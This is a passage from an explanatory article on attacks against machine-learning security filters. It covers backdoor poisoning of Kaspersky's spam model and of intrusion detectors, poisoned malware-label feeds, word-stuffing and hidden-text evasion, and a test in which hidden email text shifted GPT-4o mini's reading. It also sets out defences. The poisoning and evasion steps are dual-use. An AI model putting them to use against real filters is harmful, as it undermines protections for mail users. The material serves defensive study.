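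A curated test set should catch errors like two recent ones at Microsoft. In April 2025, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, the company's mail service for organisations, flagged legitimate emails as spam for two days because they resembled real spam. Emails with links to Adobe were particularly affected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. The next day, according to Borncity's *Exchange Online* (2025), a model began to mark mail from Gmail accounts as spam, and Microsoft fixed this in early May. Microsoft described both incidents as model errors, not attacks. A test set with enough ordinary mail from Gmail accounts would probably have revealed the second error.

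Replacing a bad model or rule does not undo its earlier decisions. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* reported that Exchange Online began quarantining legitimate messages on 5 February 2026 because new detection criteria wrongly identified their links as phishing. Five days later, Microsoft found a problem in the process for unblocking the links. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* described the recovery on 11 February as partial.

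### How Kaspersky's filter gets its labels

The security company Kaspersky tested similar safeguards by attacking one of its own models, DeepQuarantine. Spam filters often miss the first messages of a campaign but catch them after the next update. DeepQuarantine temporarily holds suspicious messages that the other filters have let through. The filters then rescan these messages with their latest rules and deliver any that still look legitimate.

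Benkovich, Dedenok and Golubev (2020), in *DeepQuarantine for Suspicious Mail*, explained that the model never reads the text of an email. It uses three items from the technical headers:

- the Message-ID, a unique identifier that usually ends in the sender's domain;
- the order in which the headers appear;
- the X-Mailer field, which names the program that wrote the email.

Mail programs build these headers in characteristic ways, and spammers who imitate them often make mistakes.

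The researchers trained the model, a neural network, on 120 million messages and tested it on 40 million later ones. About 40% of the messages were spam. Recall was 82.3%, and precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, was 99.8%, so the model held about 13.2 million spam messages and delayed about 26,000 legitimate ones. In four weeks of real use, it detected up to 30% of the spam that Kaspersky's filters had previously missed. If the model exceeds its time limit for a message, the system fails open and delivers the message without the model's result.

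The model's training labels come from Kaspersky's main anti-spam engine, without any user reports. The engine scans messages on customers' systems, and if a customer has agreed to share data, it sends the headers and its verdict to Kaspersky. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, an article on Kaspersky's research site, shows how an attacker could exploit this to disrupt a rival company's mail:

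1. Find out which mail program the rival uses and what headers it produces.
2. Write spam with similar headers, and put something blatant in the text, such as a known phishing link.
3. Send it to Kaspersky's customers. The engine blocks it, and the headers enter the training data with the label "spam".

The label is correct, but it is based on the text, which DeepQuarantine does not process. The model can only link the label to the headers, which look like the rival's. The attack resembles the spam that blocked a competitor's bid in the SpamBayes tests, except that the attacker copies headers instead of guessing words.

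### Five million messages, or a hundred thousand

The researchers added imitation headers directly to the training and test data, in shares from 0.1% to 10%, instead of sending spam. They then measured how the model scored real emails from the company they chose as the victim.

In the first experiment, the fake Message-IDs contained the victim's domain and a random identifier of the right length. The other two items matched the victim's real mail. When about 5% of the training messages were fake, the model strongly favoured quarantining the victim's emails. If Kaspersky trains on 100 million messages, an attacker would have to supply five million fakes, and Securelist expected monitoring systems to notice that many.

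Some mail programs include the date and time in the Message-ID. In the second experiment, the researchers gave the fake Message-IDs a timestamp from the day Kaspersky would release the new model. The timestamp acted as a backdoor marker, and 0.1% poison (100,000 messages in 100 million) was now enough to shift the model towards quarantining the victim's mail that day. This was a fiftieth as many poisoned messages as before.

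The researchers hid one part of the headers at a time to see how each affected the score. With 0.1% poison, the model relied on the start of the domain, the mail program and the header order. With 1%, it relied mostly on the timestamp, and it also quarantined more mail from other companies whose Message-IDs began with a timestamp. This attacker might do better with less poison, because false positives at many companies are more likely to be noticed.

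Precision and recall hardly changed in either experiment, partly because the researchers had added the same share of poison to the test data and labeled it "spam", so flagging the fake headers counted as a success. The victim's real emails were also too few to affect the results much. In a test like the one in 2020, with 26,000 false positives, quarantining another 4,000 legitimate emails would lower precision from 99.80% to 99.77%. The operator would see almost no change in precision even if the victim lost contact with customers.

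Securelist warns that such a model could cut off the victim's correspondence with Kaspersky's customers. That may overstate the damage, since the system delivers a quarantined email if the second scan finds nothing wrong. The email would then just arrive late, unless Kaspersky had meanwhile written a new rule against the same headers. A delay can still do harm if the email is an urgent order or a bid with a deadline.

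### Comparing the scores of the old and new models

The researchers next looked for a release test that could detect a change affecting only a few senders. Standard statistical tests didn't help. With large samples, the tests showed significant differences even between two models trained on clean mail. With smaller ones, they often showed no difference, because the sample might not include any of the victim's emails.

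The team then compared how the old and new models score legitimate mail, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores has to move to match another. In its simplest form, it is

*W* = ∫ |*F*_old(*s*) − *F*_new(*s*)| d*s*

where *F*(*s*) is the share of emails with a score of *s* or less. If both models score the same number of emails, there is an easier way to calculate it. Sort each model's scores from lowest to highest, pair them in that order, and average the differences.

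For example, suppose an old model and two retrained models each score the same five legitimate emails. The poisoned model gives the victim's email a score of 0.93, up from 0.03 in the old model.

| Model | Sorted spam scores | Distance from old model |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | – |
| New, clean data | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.004 |
| New, poisoned data | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.93 | 0.18 |

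Only one email's score changed much, but the distance is 45 times as large as for the clean model because the measure depends on how far scores move as well as how many move. One email whose score rises by 0.90 adds as much to the distance as 90 emails whose scores each rise by 0.01.

The operator still has to decide how large a distance is suspicious. To measure how much scores vary without an attack, the researchers repeatedly sampled the scores of models trained on clean data from different periods and recorded the distances between them. A new model fails the test if its distance from the old one is too large for this variation to explain. Normal models passed, and the test found significant differences in the first two attacks.

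The test may be less useful for a victim that sends very little mail. If one in 10,000 legitimate emails comes from the victim, and the scores of the victim's emails rise by 0.90, the distance grows by only 0.00009. A harmless rise of 0.0001 in every score would have a larger effect. The operator could run a separate test for each important sender, but with thousands of senders, some tests would fail by chance.

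### A backdoor that opens a year later

Because an attacker is unlikely to know when Kaspersky will release a model, the researchers used a timestamp one year after the release in a third experiment. The poisoned model passed every test, including the Wasserstein test. No legitimate email carried that date yet, so the model scored the victim's current mail normally, and its distance from the old model was no larger than usual.

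A silent trial on current traffic has the same weakness, as does Securelist's version of a dark launch, which gives the new model to a small pilot group of customers. A curated set would help only if it included emails with future dates.

The experiment shows that a delayed backdoor can escape detection at release, but it does not show that the backdoor would still work a year later. By then Kaspersky would probably have retrained the model on newer mail, perhaps several times. The backdoor would survive only if the poisoned data stayed in the training set or the attacker kept sending it.

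Securelist recommends auditing the training data for backdoors and testing how well the model resists them. Input validation might be enough for this marker. The operator could reject any training example whose Message-ID has a date far from the day the email arrived. This would exclude some legitimate mail from computers with wrong clocks, and it would not catch a marker that looks normal, such as an unusual but valid order of headers.

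### Fake engagement in 2025 and 2026

Companies that want to send sales emails to strangers can now buy false "not spam" reports as part of a service called "warm-up", in which a network of accounts exchanges messages with a new sender and simulates interest in them. One provider, Warmy, promises "a history of opens, replies, and moves out of spam" on its page *Email Deliverability*.

Google has acted against some of these services. GMass closed its warm-up network of more than 80,000 accounts in January 2023, after Google threatened to cut off its access to the Gmail API. GMass could have connected to the accounts another way, but expected Google to detect that too. Enforcement seems to have been uneven, since in November 2025 Google's add-on marketplace listed WarmInbox, which advertised simulated opens, clicks and replies.

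The same month, M3AAWG, an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft, Apple and Yahoo, condemned sales emails that pose as personal messages, according to Spam Resource's *New M3AAWG publication* (2025). emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* reported that the group criticised simulated engagement, among other practices.

In September 2026 the email company Validity launched a blocklist of more than a million domains that show signs of artificial warm-up. Comcast and the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus were among those using or evaluating it. Such a list helps where source caps fail, because it identifies networks of accounts that each stay under the cap.

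Warm-up may not even help the people who pay for it. In Spam Resource (2026), an adviser to senders reports hearing once or twice a week from companies that have had trouble reaching inboxes after using such services. Many find that their domain's reputation is worse than before. Some companies don't know that a subcontractor has arranged warm-up in their name. Validity acknowledges this and offers a search tool that can show a company related domains it didn't know about.

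## Malware classifiers that retrain on samples from strangers

Unlike mail filters, which learn mostly from their own users, malware classifiers learn from files that anyone can upload and from rival companies' verdicts. Wrong labels have spread through this system several times. In March 2013 they led Microsoft's antivirus software to flag harmless programs, including printer software, affecting hundreds of thousands of customers.

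### Why antivirus firms copy each other's labels

No company has enough analysts to examine every new file by hand. Kaspersky's systems found an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than the year before (Kaspersky, *The number of the year*, 2025).

Many samples reach the industry through VirusTotal, a service that Google has owned since 2012. Anyone can submit a file, and dozens of antivirus scanners examine it (VirusTotal, *How it works*). VirusTotal shares the results with the companies behind the scanners, which use them to improve their products. It also sends antivirus labs the malware they failed to detect (Abrams, 2017, *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths*).

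Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, a set of slides from Microsoft, outline what the company did with incoming files:

1. Collect samples from customers and from other companies.
2. Inspect each file's code, run the file to see how it behaves, and look up other vendors' verdicts.
3. Combine these findings with the file's reputation, and assign a label and a malware family.
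4. Generate a signature that customers' software can use to recognise the file. A "proactive" signature can also match similar files.
5. Watch reports from customers' computers for signs of false positives.

Programs did nearly all of this, because there was so much malware and each piece circulated only briefly.

Another vendor's verdict is useful evidence, and product tests gave companies a second reason to copy it. *On the way to better testing*, a 2010 Kaspersky article on Securelist, explains that some testers used hundreds of thousands of files and could check only a fraction of them. They labeled the rest partly by running many scanners. If several scanners wrongly flagged a clean file, a product that correctly ignored it lost marks.

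A German computer magazine tested how far a false label would spread. It created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky then repeated the experiment with 20 clean files, adding false detections for ten of them. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged those ten. *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), from Kaspersky's rival ESET, objected that several of the vendors had detected only one or two files. Kaspersky's Securelist conceded that aggressive detection rules probably explained some of the matches. It gave no results for the other ten files, which would have shown how many alarms to expect without a false label.

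Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent a testing lab slightly modified clean files, but told the lab truthfully that they were clean. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of all the products did a week later. Sharov called it unacceptable for companies to sell products that merely follow others. In the comments below the article, a reader named Kurt Wismer defended the practice, arguing that rival vendors are the source least likely to supply garbage and that rechecking all their work would defeat the purpose of sharing it.

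Labelling samples by vendors' matching verdicts is a reasonable way to save labour as long as somebody has examined the file. But if vendors copy one another, 15 matching verdicts may all result from a single mistake.

### Clean files with fragments of malware signatures

The attack on Microsoft exploited both the copying and the automatic signatures. Somebody inserted fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise malware into clean files, then uploaded about 300 of these files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides a user's address. Many vendors passed the files on and wrote signatures for them. Microsoft's automation treated the files as disguised malware but based a proactive signature on their clean code, so the signature also matched the genuine software.

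Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, report that Microsoft issued three wrong detections on 7 March, one day after the poisoned files arrived. The detections flagged an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a small utility program as malware. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours.

From late April, Microsoft saw about 2,000 more files, this time junk that nobody had found on a real computer. The sender seemed to be looking for weaknesses in signatures that identified a file by a short checksum. Different files can share a checksum, and one junk file had the same signature as VisualBoyAdvance, a legitimate program. Microsoft described this as "almost" a false positive. Two of the crafted files ended up in the August test set of AV-Test, a company that rates antivirus products, so a product could have earned credit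 for detecting junk.

Microsoft responded with input validation. It began detecting crafted clean files automatically and giving them only signatures that match one exact file, checked with a much longer fingerprint. If one of these files turns out to be malicious, its signature will miss any variants. Microsoft also proposed that companies state where they found each sample they share.

Kaspersky had a similar problem in November 2012. The company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, wrote in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015) that for several months its lab had received altered copies of the Steam games client, the Mail.ru game centre and the QQ messenger. Someone had added malicious code exactly where automatic systems would look for it. The lab stored several dozen of these files as malware. When the developers released updates to the programs, Kaspersky's products blocked them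 because they closely resembled the stored files.

### The accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015 Reuters reported, citing two anonymous former employees, that Kaspersky itself had run such attacks. iTnews ran the report as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. The former employees said the company had caused false positives at Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other rivals on and off for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies for copying. They also said engineers added bad code to a common program and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal, which matches what Microsoft found.

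Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusation "meritless and simply false". It said that its 2010 experiment was a one-time test with harmless files, which it had made public, and that it was among the victims in 2012. Sharov, whose company competed with Kaspersky in Russia, also doubted the story.

Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on Microsoft, and Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit. An executive at Avast, where employees had found many doctored network drivers, suspected malware writers who wanted some fun. The public evidence shows that somebody poisoned the shared feeds but does not identify the culprit.

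By 2015, security executives said false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies no longer accepted competitors' verdicts so readily. AVG's former technology chief said waves of bad samples had arrived about four times a year for four years, and stopped after AVG installed special filters and improved its detection. Junk still entered the feeds later. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records a case that McAfee reported in which someone used a code-altering tool to produce many variants of one ransomware file. Some could not run, but scanners still assigned them to the same ransomware family.

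### Poisoning a classifier through its feed

These attackers wanted clean files labeled as malware. An integrity attack needs the opposite mistake, malware labeled as clean. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, tested this on a classifier for Windows programs. They divided their data, half malware and half legitimate files, into four parts:

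- 40% to train the defender's first classifier;
- 20% to act as the incoming feed;
- 20% to train a filter that checks the feed;
- 20% to test the results.

The attacker is "gray-box", meaning they know roughly which features the defender uses but don't have the defender's private training data or model. They train a substitute classifier on public data and alter malware until the substitute classifies it as harmless, hoping the defender's system will make the same mistake.

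The altered programs must still work, so the attacker only adds to them. One method adds entries to the import table, the list of outside functions a program calls. The other adds whole sections copied from legitimate programs. The lightest version of the attack made two import changes, and the heaviest made eight import changes and added eight sections.

The table shows the defender's results after retraining with the poisoned files labeled "benign".

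| Changes to each poisoned file | Poison in training data | Recall | False-positive rate | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.60 |
| 2 imports | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.79 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.67 |
| 2 imports, 2 sections | 5.24% | 93.5% | 2.1% | 0.68 |
| 5 imports, 5 sections | 6.68% | 93.0% | 1.9% | 0.70 |
| 8 imports, 8 sections | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.70 |

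The lightest changes did by far the most damage, despite involving the least poison. They raised the number of malicious files the classifier missed from 53 to 140 out of 1,000. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that lightly altered files lie closer to the boundary between malware and legitimate software. Heavily altered files also contain a lot of copied material, so the classifier may learn to associate the "benign" label with that material rather than the malware.

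The two import changes may have mattered less than the wrong labels. With the changes, the attacker's substitute accepted only 2.9% of the files it had previously caught. The substitute had accepted about 30% of the malware before any changes, so most of the files that got past it were simply hard to recognise. When the researchers gave the poisoned files their correct labels, the defender's performance stayed stable.

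In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data of four kinds of network classifier in four ways. Labels were again the weak point, with wrong ones doing the most harm and reducing accuracy by up to 40%. Classifiers that combine many decision trees, as the one in the malware study does, held up better than the others.

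The attack also damaged the classifier less than the fall in recall suggests. The classifier's alarm threshold rose, which also cut its false-positive rate from 3.2% to 0.9%. Across all possible thresholds, its score fell only from 0.9922 to 0.9918 out of 1. The threshold probably rose because the defender aims for few false positives, and malware labeled "benign" counts as a false positive whenever the classifier flags it. If so, an operator could recover much of the lost recall by setting the threshold on a small set of trusted files, but the researchers did not test this.

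### A filter that requires agreement

The proposed defence checks each file before it enters the training data. Three models classify the file separately, one using how often each byte value occurs, one using text strings and the libraries the program uses, and one using the file's structure. If all three assign the same label, the system adds the file to the training set with that label. Otherwise it leaves the file out or sends it to an analyst.

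This filter stopped 95.6% of the poisoned files with eight import changes and eight added sections, but those files had reduced the classifier's recall by less than two percentage points. Files with two import changes reduced recall by almost nine points, and Dolejš and colleagues do not report what share of them the filter stopped. They write that the structural model detects import changes well, so the filter may work against these files too. They did not report the classifier's recall after training on the filtered feed.

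Nearly all the protection came from the structural model, which caught 94.2% of the poisoned files by itself. The byte model caught 25.0% and the content model 18.4%, and adding both to the structural model raised the total by only 1.4 percentage points. They may also account for much of the clean data that the filter rejects, since the byte model had an error rate of 11.6% on the test files and the content model 9.2%, compared with 5.7% for the structural model.

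An operator might still want all three models, because the attacker designed the poison to get past a substitute classifier, not this filter. Someone who knew about the structural model could try to imitate the structure of legitimate files, just as attackers adapted to single outlier scores. The other two models might then catch more.

### Losing 15.5% of the feed

The filter kept 84.5% of the clean data. At that rate, a company that receives 500,000 clean samples a day would lose 77,500 of them, or more than 28 million a year. Reviewing the rejected files at one minute each would take about 160 analysts working eight-hour shifts, and a proper analysis takes much longer.

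Most of that work would be on honest files. Suppose 5,000 of the 500,000 samples are poisoned. The filter stops 4,780 of them and lets 220 through, but it also rejects 76,725 honest files, so only about one in 17 rejected files is poisoned.

Losing a random 15% of its samples might not matter to a company with so many, since many files are near-copies of others. But the filter rejects files on which its models disagree, and models trained on older malware are most likely to disagree about something new. Real scanners also disagree about new files. Abrams describes a malicious file that three of 39 scanners detected on 5 June 2017 and that 34 of 61 detected four days later on a different service. A filter that required agreement would have excluded this file when it was most useful for training a classifier.

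Dolejš and colleagues did not measure which clean files the filter rejected, and their data split did not separate older malware from newer. The loss among new families could therefore be well above 15.5%.

A company could hold disputed files for a few days and check them again, much as Kaspersky's DeepQuarantine does with suspicious mail. This would have worked for the file in June 2017, though the company would have learned about it four days late. But waiting helps only if the scanners' verdicts are independent. The German magazine's clean file also gained detections over time, all of them wrong.

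The study is small. It used a subset of 12,500 files, reserving 1,400 malicious ones for the attacker to alter, and it tested a single round of poisoning. An attacker could also poison a real feed slowly.

### Backdoors from a few poisoned flows

The poisoning in the malware study lowered recall, but a backdoor can leave recall unchanged. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a neural network that classifies network flows by more than 80 features, such as duration and the time between packets. The marker was an altered value in one or two of these features, and an attack that carried it would be classified as benign.

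Poisoning 0.001% of the training data, or one flow in 100,000, created a backdoor that worked 28% of the time for brute-force password-guessing attacks. The backdoor worked 79% of the time at 0.002% and always worked at 0.005%. Timing features made the best markers, and some pairs of features worked better than either feature alone. With the pairs, the detector's accuracy on normal data stayed at about 97%, so accuracy tests would miss the backdoor.

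To find a marker, the researchers examine the trained model:

1. Take attack flows that the model recognises, and change one feature at a time. Add a fixed amount to it, replace it with a fixed value, or copy values from benign flows.
2. Record the smallest change that makes the model accept a large share of the attacks, such as 80%, and the highest share that any change achieves.
3. Train a second model of the same design to imitate normal behaviour, using a small set of trusted data, and repeat the search on it.
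4. Rank the features by how much the two models differ.

The comparison is necessary because even a clean model is sensitive to some features. In one test, the poisoned feature ranked 21st when the researchers looked at the suspect model alone, but first when they compared the two models.

The ranking in step 4 combines two differences. Let *a* be the difference in the smallest successful change and *b* the difference in the highest success rate, each divided by the largest value found for any feature. The score is

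score = (*a* + *b* + √(*a*² + *b*²)) ÷ 3

When the researchers poisoned flow duration, that feature had *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.88, which gives a score of 1.07, compared with 0.67 for the next-highest feature. The result was less clear when they poisoned the total time between returning packets. That feature scored 0.889, behind the number of returning packets per second at 0.914. The two features are closely related, but an operator who acted only on the top-scoring feature would have looked for the wrong marker.

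The operator can then repair the detector in two ways. One is to find the training examples that contain the marker, remove or correct them, and retrain. The other, which doesn't need the original training data, is to switch off the neurons that respond most strongly to the marker, one at a time, until the backdoor mostly stops working, and then train the network briefly on new clean data.

| Poisoned training data | Backdoor success before repair | After switching off neurons |
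|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

The repair worked well at every level except 0.005%, the lowest level at which the backdoor had always succeeded. At that level, about a quarter of the marked attacks still got through after the repair. Spelter and colleagues did not explain this exception, so an operator should test the backdoor again after the repair.

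Unlike the malware filter, this method does not discard a fixed part of every day's feed, but it requires extra computing time and some data that the operator can trust. It searches one feature at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that a marker spread over several features can weaken the signal for each. The published rankings cover only single-feature markers, on one dataset and one type of neural network.

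## Emails padded with text that readers never see

A spammer who doesn't want to wait for a filter to retrain can put junk in the message itself, either harmless words that lower its spam score or invisible characters that break up suspicious words. Microsoft (2026) found invisible characters in up to 2.37 million messages a day from one phishing campaign.

### Why innocent words lower a score

Many early spam filters used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and adds the evidence up:

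score = log [P(spam) ÷ P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) ÷ P(word | legitimate)]

The first term depends on the share of all mail that is spam. Words more common in spam then raise the score, and words more common in legitimate mail lower it.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, "rewards" is eight times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and "expires" is four times as common. The odds that a message with both words is spam are 32 to 1. If the spammer adds three words that are each four times as common in legitimate mail, the odds are divided by 64. The filter then calculates that the message is twice as likely to be legitimate as spam, although the sales pitch hasn't changed.

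Repeating a single word can get spam past a filter that counts repetitions. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) added the word "one" 1,000 times to a message that the filter POPFile had rated 99.98% likely to be spam. In the victim's mail, "one" was only slightly more typical of legitimate messages, so each copy multiplied the odds that the message was legitimate by about 1.15. A thousand copies multiplied them by about 10^62, and POPFile accepted the message. By the same arithmetic, 61 copies would have been enough. The attack doesn't work on SpamBayes, which ignores repetitions.

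### Random words and chosen words

In the early 2000s, experts disagreed about whether random words could defeat Bayesian spam filters. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that their opinions matched the kind of filter they had. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds, claimed that the trick worked, while Process Software and the programmer Paul Graham, who had Bayesian filters, said it didn't. Graham argued that the most useful words, such as the names of a recipient's friends, differ from person to person, and spammers can't know them.

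Experiments gave mixed results. When Graham-Cumming added random words to spam, only 0.04% of the messages got through. Wittel and Wu found in 2004 that adding 100 random words or 50 common ones could get spam past SpamBayes, but neither worked against another filter, CRM-114. Critics replied that the test emails had very few headers, which filters normally use as evidence. Graham-Cumming concluded that attacks on Bayesian filters were real, but either impractical or possible to defeat.

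Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, showed that the choice of words matters most. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which sets all the word weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

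| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Test messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | never works | never works | none |
| Common in English | 898 | 845 | none |
| Common in public texts but rare in spam | 112 | 149 | none |
| By testing until enough words help | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| By testing for the best words | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

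Random words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them. The third method was much better, but its figures are based on the best source of words for each filter. The figure of 112 words for naive Bayes came from using Reuters news articles, but the other filter would have needed 735 words from that source.

To test which words help a message get past the filter, the attacker needs an email account that the filter protects. The attacker finds a message that the filter only just blocks and adds one dictionary word at a time. If the message gets through, the word is useful. Bursztein recommends limiting the rate of such probing and giving senders as little feedback as possible, as late as possible.

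Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective defence. When they added up to 100 tested words per message, the filters blocked between 63% and nearly 100% less spam than before. After retraining on mail that included stuffed spam, the filters blocked almost as much as before the attack, or slightly more. However, this retraining also exposes the filter to dictionary attacks.

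### From duplicate parts to hidden text

Readers would notice a hundred stray words, so spammers hide them. An email can contain several parts, such as a plain-text version, a formatted version and attachments. Bursztein describes a spammer who discovered that if the same part appeared several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer added an invisible first part full of reputable domains, hoping they would make the filter more likely to accept the message. Bursztein does not report how often this worked.

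Most hidden text now relies on HTML, the code for formatted emails, and CSS, the style rules that set the size, colour and position of text. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls the technique "hidden text salting" and saw more of it in the second half of 2024. Its 2025 reports include these examples:

| Company impersonated | What was hidden | What it was meant to confuse |
|---|---|---|
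| Wells Fargo | Random characters inside the company's name | Software that looks for brand names |
| Norton LifeLock | Zero-width characters inside the company's name | Software that looks for brand names |
| Harbor Freight | French words and sentences | Language detection |
| Outlook | Random characters inside phrases such as "Password Expiry Notice" | Keyword filters |

The French text worked on at least one component, since Microsoft's mail filter recorded the English email as French.

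Cisco Talos also gave the full source of the Outlook email to GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. A little hidden text changed the model's description of the email's intent from "neutral" to "positive". In another test, hidden text changed its answer from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". Both examples were constructed and used a model much weaker than today's best, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed.

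The hidden passages have since become longer. In May 2026 the email security company Sublime Security described a phishing email that contained a copied newsletter. IT Brew reported that another contained a whole romance novel. Sublime said that whether this fools AI filters depends on how rich the hidden text is and how weak the other signs of phishing are. Its own filter caught the newsletter email because of signals such as suspicious links and a first-time sender.

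Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes a campaign that has sent more than a million emails since April about fake gift cards and expiring reward points. Hidden stories and project notes in the emails added words such as "puppy" and "training" to dilute words such as "rewards". Language models can write a different story for every email at almost no cost, which makes it harder to recognise a campaign by its padding. Barracuda sells email security, and its figure counts the emails it detected, so it doesn't show how many fooled a filter.

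The campaign that Microsoft studied used hardly any padding. It advertised business loans and put one invisible character inside words such as "funding", so that a search for the whole word would fail. The character came from a block of Unicode (the standard list of characters for computers) originally meant for labelling languages. AI security researchers had made the block well known by using it to hide instructions to language models. Microsoft's search for such instructions matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The high volume lasted about three months, with pauses at weekends.

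Other layers of Microsoft's defences, such as sender reputation and link checks, flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on these characters, so the trick gained the attackers little against Microsoft. But the rest could still have been as many as 23,700 messages on the busiest day, and a filter that relies mainly on keywords would miss more.

### Cleaning a message step by step

Suppose the following email arrives. Curly brackets mark characters that would otherwise be invisible or look normal.

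```
<p>Your pass<span style="font-size:0">kiwi</span>word
   ex{zero-width space}pires today.</p>
<p>Sign in to keep your {Cyrillic a}ccount.</p>
<div style="display:none">The puppy slept beside
   my training notes.</div>
<p>thanks thanks thanks thanks thanks thanks</p>
```

The filter works on a copy, so the recipient still gets the original:

1. **Parse the message as the mail program would.** Decode each part and keep only the parts that the recipient's program displays. In the Gmail case, this would have removed the invisible first part. The subject line needs the same treatment. Kopriva (2025), in *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line*, found one with soft hyphens, which are normally invisible, inside words such as "Password". The subject was also encoded, so a filter would have found the hyphens only after decoding it.
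2. **Discard invisible text.** Apply all the style rules, then delete anything too small, transparent, off the screen or otherwise hidden. This removes "kiwi" and the puppy. Checking for one hiding method is not enough, because the emails that Barracuda found combined several in case a security tool reversed one of them.
3. **Normalise the characters.** Delete zero-width characters where they have no proper use, and replace look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic "а", with the letters they imitate.
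4. **Cap length and repetition.** Count "thanks" once, or at most a few times, and limit how much text can affect the score. With a cap of ten, the word "one" in the POPFile attack would have changed the odds by a factor of four instead of 10^62.
5. **Score the result, and compare it with the rendered image.** Draw the message as it would appear on screen, extract the text from the picture, and score that too. If the two texts differ a lot, the cleaner has probably missed something.

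The filter then scores this text:

```
Your password expires today.
Sign in to keep your account.
thanks
```

It can also record what it removed, since random characters inside "password" are good evidence of phishing.

Step 3 depends on a list of look-alike characters, which someone has to keep up to date. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) measured how much the list matters for detecting business email fraud. One classifier caught 93% of the altered messages with a full list but only 51% with an empty one. A second classifier, which relied on whole words, caught about 99% either way, probably because the messages still contained enough unaltered words.

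Training a filter on examples of these tricks works less well than normalising the text. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition to detect machine-written text, look-alike characters were the hardest attack to resist without cleaning the text first, even though the teams had the code that produced them. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that training text-message filters on some tricks protected them against closely related ones, but much less against look-alike characters. Combining several models and blocking a message even when only a minority classified it as spam helped a lot, but it also blocked more legitimate messages, which may be acceptable for marketing messages but not for a bank's login codes.

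### RETVec

Google took another approach in 2023 with RETVec, a text encoder that tolerates altered spelling. A neural network can't process words directly, so an encoder first turns them into lists of numbers. Many encoders have a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. If a spammer changes "funding" to "fundlng", such an encoder may split it into unfamiliar pieces that are of little use to the filter.

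Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, explain that their encoder has no vocabulary. It works as follows:

1. Take up to 16 characters of a word and write each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits. This gives 384 digits.
2. Pass them through a small neural network that turns them into 256 numbers.

The researchers trained this network on words from 157 languages and on copies of those words with characters deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped. As a result, the network gives a word and its altered copies similar numbers, so a filter that recognises "funding" will probably also recognise "fundlng".

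Google (2023) reported that RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%. The 38% means that, in the paper's test on Google's internal data, the new version caught 38% of the spam that the old one would have missed. This raised recall by about 0.51 percentage points, so out of a million spam messages, the old version would have missed about 13,400 and the new one about 8,300. That is a large improvement for a service of Gmail's size, especially with a model that needs less computing power.

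RETVec makes character tricks less effective but doesn't stop them. In a test on a classifier of news articles, attacks that altered characters succeeded 45% of the time with RETVec, compared with 71% with SentencePiece, a widely used encoder. RETVec's 16-character limit may be another weakness, because a spammer could insert enough invisible characters to push most of a word past it. RETVec also doesn't protect against a hidden story with perfect spelling, so the filter still has to remove invisible text.

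Google has since added a large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam. Wen (2024) reports in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that this model alone blocks 20% more spam than before, but does not give a false-positive rate or say whether the model uses RETVec.

### What cleaning can break

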